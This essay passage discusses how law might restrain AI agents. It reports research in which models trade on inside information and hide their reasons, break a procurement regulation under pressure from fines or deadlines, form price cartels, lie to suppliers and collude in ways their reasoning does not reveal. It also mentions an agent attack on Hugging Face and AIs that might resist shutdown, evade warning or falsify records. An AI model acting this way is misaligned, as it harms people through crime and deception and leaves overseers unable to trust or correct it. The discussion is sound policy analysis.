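An AI agent cannot fear prison as an executive does, so the threat has to fall on a person. Prosecutors usually must show that this person intended the crime or knew about it, and if agents plan an attack among themselves, it may be that no person did either. A legislature could make it a crime to supervise agents recklessly, but that would still restrain the company's staff rather than the agents.

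An agent also has no assets, so it is judgment-proof from the start, and its victims can collect only from whoever built or used it. A large developer can pay for a good deal of harm, but a small firm running a powerful agent may be no better able to pay than the small drillers who left their wells unplugged.

A court may order changes to an AI model years after people have stopped using it. Courts could take years over tobacco because the companies were still selling the same product when the cases ended. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, lasted about two and a half days, ending when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. When METR's investigators arrived later that month, they could not question the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.

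Fines deter firms because firms want money. An AI agent has no money of its own, but it may still take the risk of a fine into account on behalf of the company it works for, and researchers can test whether it does.

### Tests of obedience under pressure

An early experiment showed that a model could break the law for profit without being told to. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn put GPT-4 under pressure from its manager to perform while it traded shares in a simulation. The model traded on inside information and then hid its reasons from the manager.

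*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve newer models on buying toner for a company. A state regulation required buying from a supplier with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time.

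The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Breaking the rule would save the same amount, so it was now profitable under the deterrence condition. Five models still obeyed every time, but Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. It returned to 100% when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely. For a model like this, stating a weak penalty is worse than stating none, because the model then weighs the fine against the savings instead of treating the rule as a prohibition.

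Other results resemble the evidence on firms. Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed the law 8% of the time when it faced a small fine, and 92% when it also learned that another company had been caught, much as OSHA's press releases improved safety at neighboring workplaces. The models did worst under an ordinary deadline. When an employee said the order was urgent, no model obeyed the law more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to follow all laws regardless of what the user asked fully restored obedience in only one model.

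In the tests of deadlines and of other companies' fines, the instructions mentioned the regulation without ordering the agent to follow it, so some models may have doubted that it was binding. Most of the twelve models were open models, less capable than the best of late 2026. The violations were at least easy to see, since the agent mentioned the regulation when explaining its choice in 96% of 6,743 cases.

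Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers stronger models, which run simulated vending machines for a year to make as much money as possible. In versions with competitors, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model at one point identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later moved toward similar arrangements.

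Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. No company in the earlier cases reformed so completely between one product and the next, which supports LeCun's view that engineers can correct a machine more easily than courts can correct a firm. But the correction was narrow, because Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers about what it had paid elsewhere, as did the new models from OpenAI and xAI. This was a step backward for OpenAI, since Andon Labs had not caught its earlier models doing so.

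Some harmful conduct breaks no law. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it does not forbid them to keep prices high by watching each other. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which simulated firms run by language models divided up markets without communicating. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models as competing sellers and found that reading the models' reasoning did not reliably reveal collusion. The model whose reasoning best matched its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level.

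Such arrangements may be fragile outside the laboratory. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that they tend to break down when sellers differ in patience. Suppose that keeping prices high earns each seller $10 a week, while undercutting earns $18 once and $5 a week afterwards. To a seller that values a dollar next week at 90 cents today, cooperating is worth $100 and undercutting $63. To one that values it at 50 cents, cooperating is worth $20 and undercutting $23, so it cuts its price. If many companies used the same model with the same instructions, their sellers would differ less in patience, and collusion would be less likely to break down.

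### Proposals for bringing AI under law

The economist Robin Hanson argued for relying on law in a short blog post, *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He said that someone choosing a country to live in would care less about its people's values than about whether they obeyed laws that let a newcomer live and trade in peace. He thought people should judge future robots the same way and put their effort into good law that both sides could accept. Robots would have a reason to preserve that law, he argued, because they would need it to deal with each other.

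Hanson's argument faces the objection that AI systems could preserve property rights only for themselves. Colonial courts often protected settlers' property carefully while the settlers took other people's land. Once AI systems hold most of the power, governments will no longer be strong enough to restrain them, so Hanson's argument needs something else that would.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers build obedience to the law into AI agents. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would commit crimes for whoever controls them. Fear of prison restrains human employees, and the proposal would use training to restrain agents instead. Under the proposal, the law would give agents duties without giving them rights.

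Making AI agents obey the law is the most direct answer to the missing restraints, but the toner experiment suggests that it takes more than a line in the instructions. An agent would also have to judge unclear laws and uncertain facts, which lawyers often dispute for years. If it refused every doubtful request, it would be of little use, but if it resolved every doubt in its user's favor, it would sometimes help the user break the law. Obedience would not help with harms the law doesn't cover, such as high prices that sellers reach without an agreement, or where a government passes oppressive laws.

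Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein went further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider an AI whose goals conflict with people's. People would want to shut it down and it would want to stop them, so each side would have reason to attack first. A promise to treat the AI well would not be credible. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides would profit from continued trade and lose by fighting.

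Such rights would make fines work on an AI, because it would have something to lose. They would also let it accumulate money and spend it on lawyers and influence, as corporations do. The peace would last only while the AI gained more from trading with people than it could take by force. Salib and Goldstein's argument is therefore strongest for systems roughly as capable as people.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that courts charge companies for the risk of harms too large for any company to pay for or any insurer to cover. Courts would do this when a smaller, related accident happens. Suppose that releasing a system carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $100 million. It also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident that does $50 million of damage. If the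 smaller accident happens, the court would add $10 billion in punitive damages. The expected punitive payment is then $100 million, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe, so the company has to treat that risk as a cost even though it could never pay for the catastrophe.

The break-in at Hugging Face looks like the kind of case Weil had in mind, with modest damage and signs of a larger danger. But a judge would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and experts' estimates differ enormously. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, and in this example they are 200 times. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. That would help with ordinary accidents, as it did with fuel tanks in Michigan, but insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on.

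### Harm that nobody can reverse

Weil's plan works only if a smaller accident comes first. Most of the legal successes against companies also required harm to happen first. OSHA cut the limit for vinyl chloride after workers had died, and governments agreed to limit CFCs after the ozone layer had thinned. Those harms were terrible for their victims, but society kept functioning and could learn from them and pass a rule.

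Suppose a technology has a 5% chance each year of causing a disaster, and governments always fix the problem completely after the first one. The chance of a disaster within 50 years is 92%. If it kills a hundred people, historians will record one accident followed by an effective reform, and will rightly credit the law. But the same legal system will have failed completely if the disaster destroys the society that would have made the reform. The law's record before the disaster would be the same in either case, so a good record of correcting mistakes doesn't show that the law would prevent a disaster that nobody could correct afterwards.

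Smaller failures can still give warning. The break-in prompted investigations, tighter safeguards and a lawsuit without doing lasting damage, and a series of such incidents might let people fix the causes before anything irreversible happened. This depends on early failures resembling later ones. An AI would give no warning if it misbehaved only when it was strong enough to succeed, or if it falsified its records well.

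The most relevant evidence for irreversible harm is therefore the few cases in which law acted before the damage. The clearest is Frances Kelsey's refusal, at the FDA, to approve thalidomide. The drug still reached some American women through trials, so a similar agency for AI would have to examine systems still in testing as well as finished products. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and included experimental models that OpenAI had not released.
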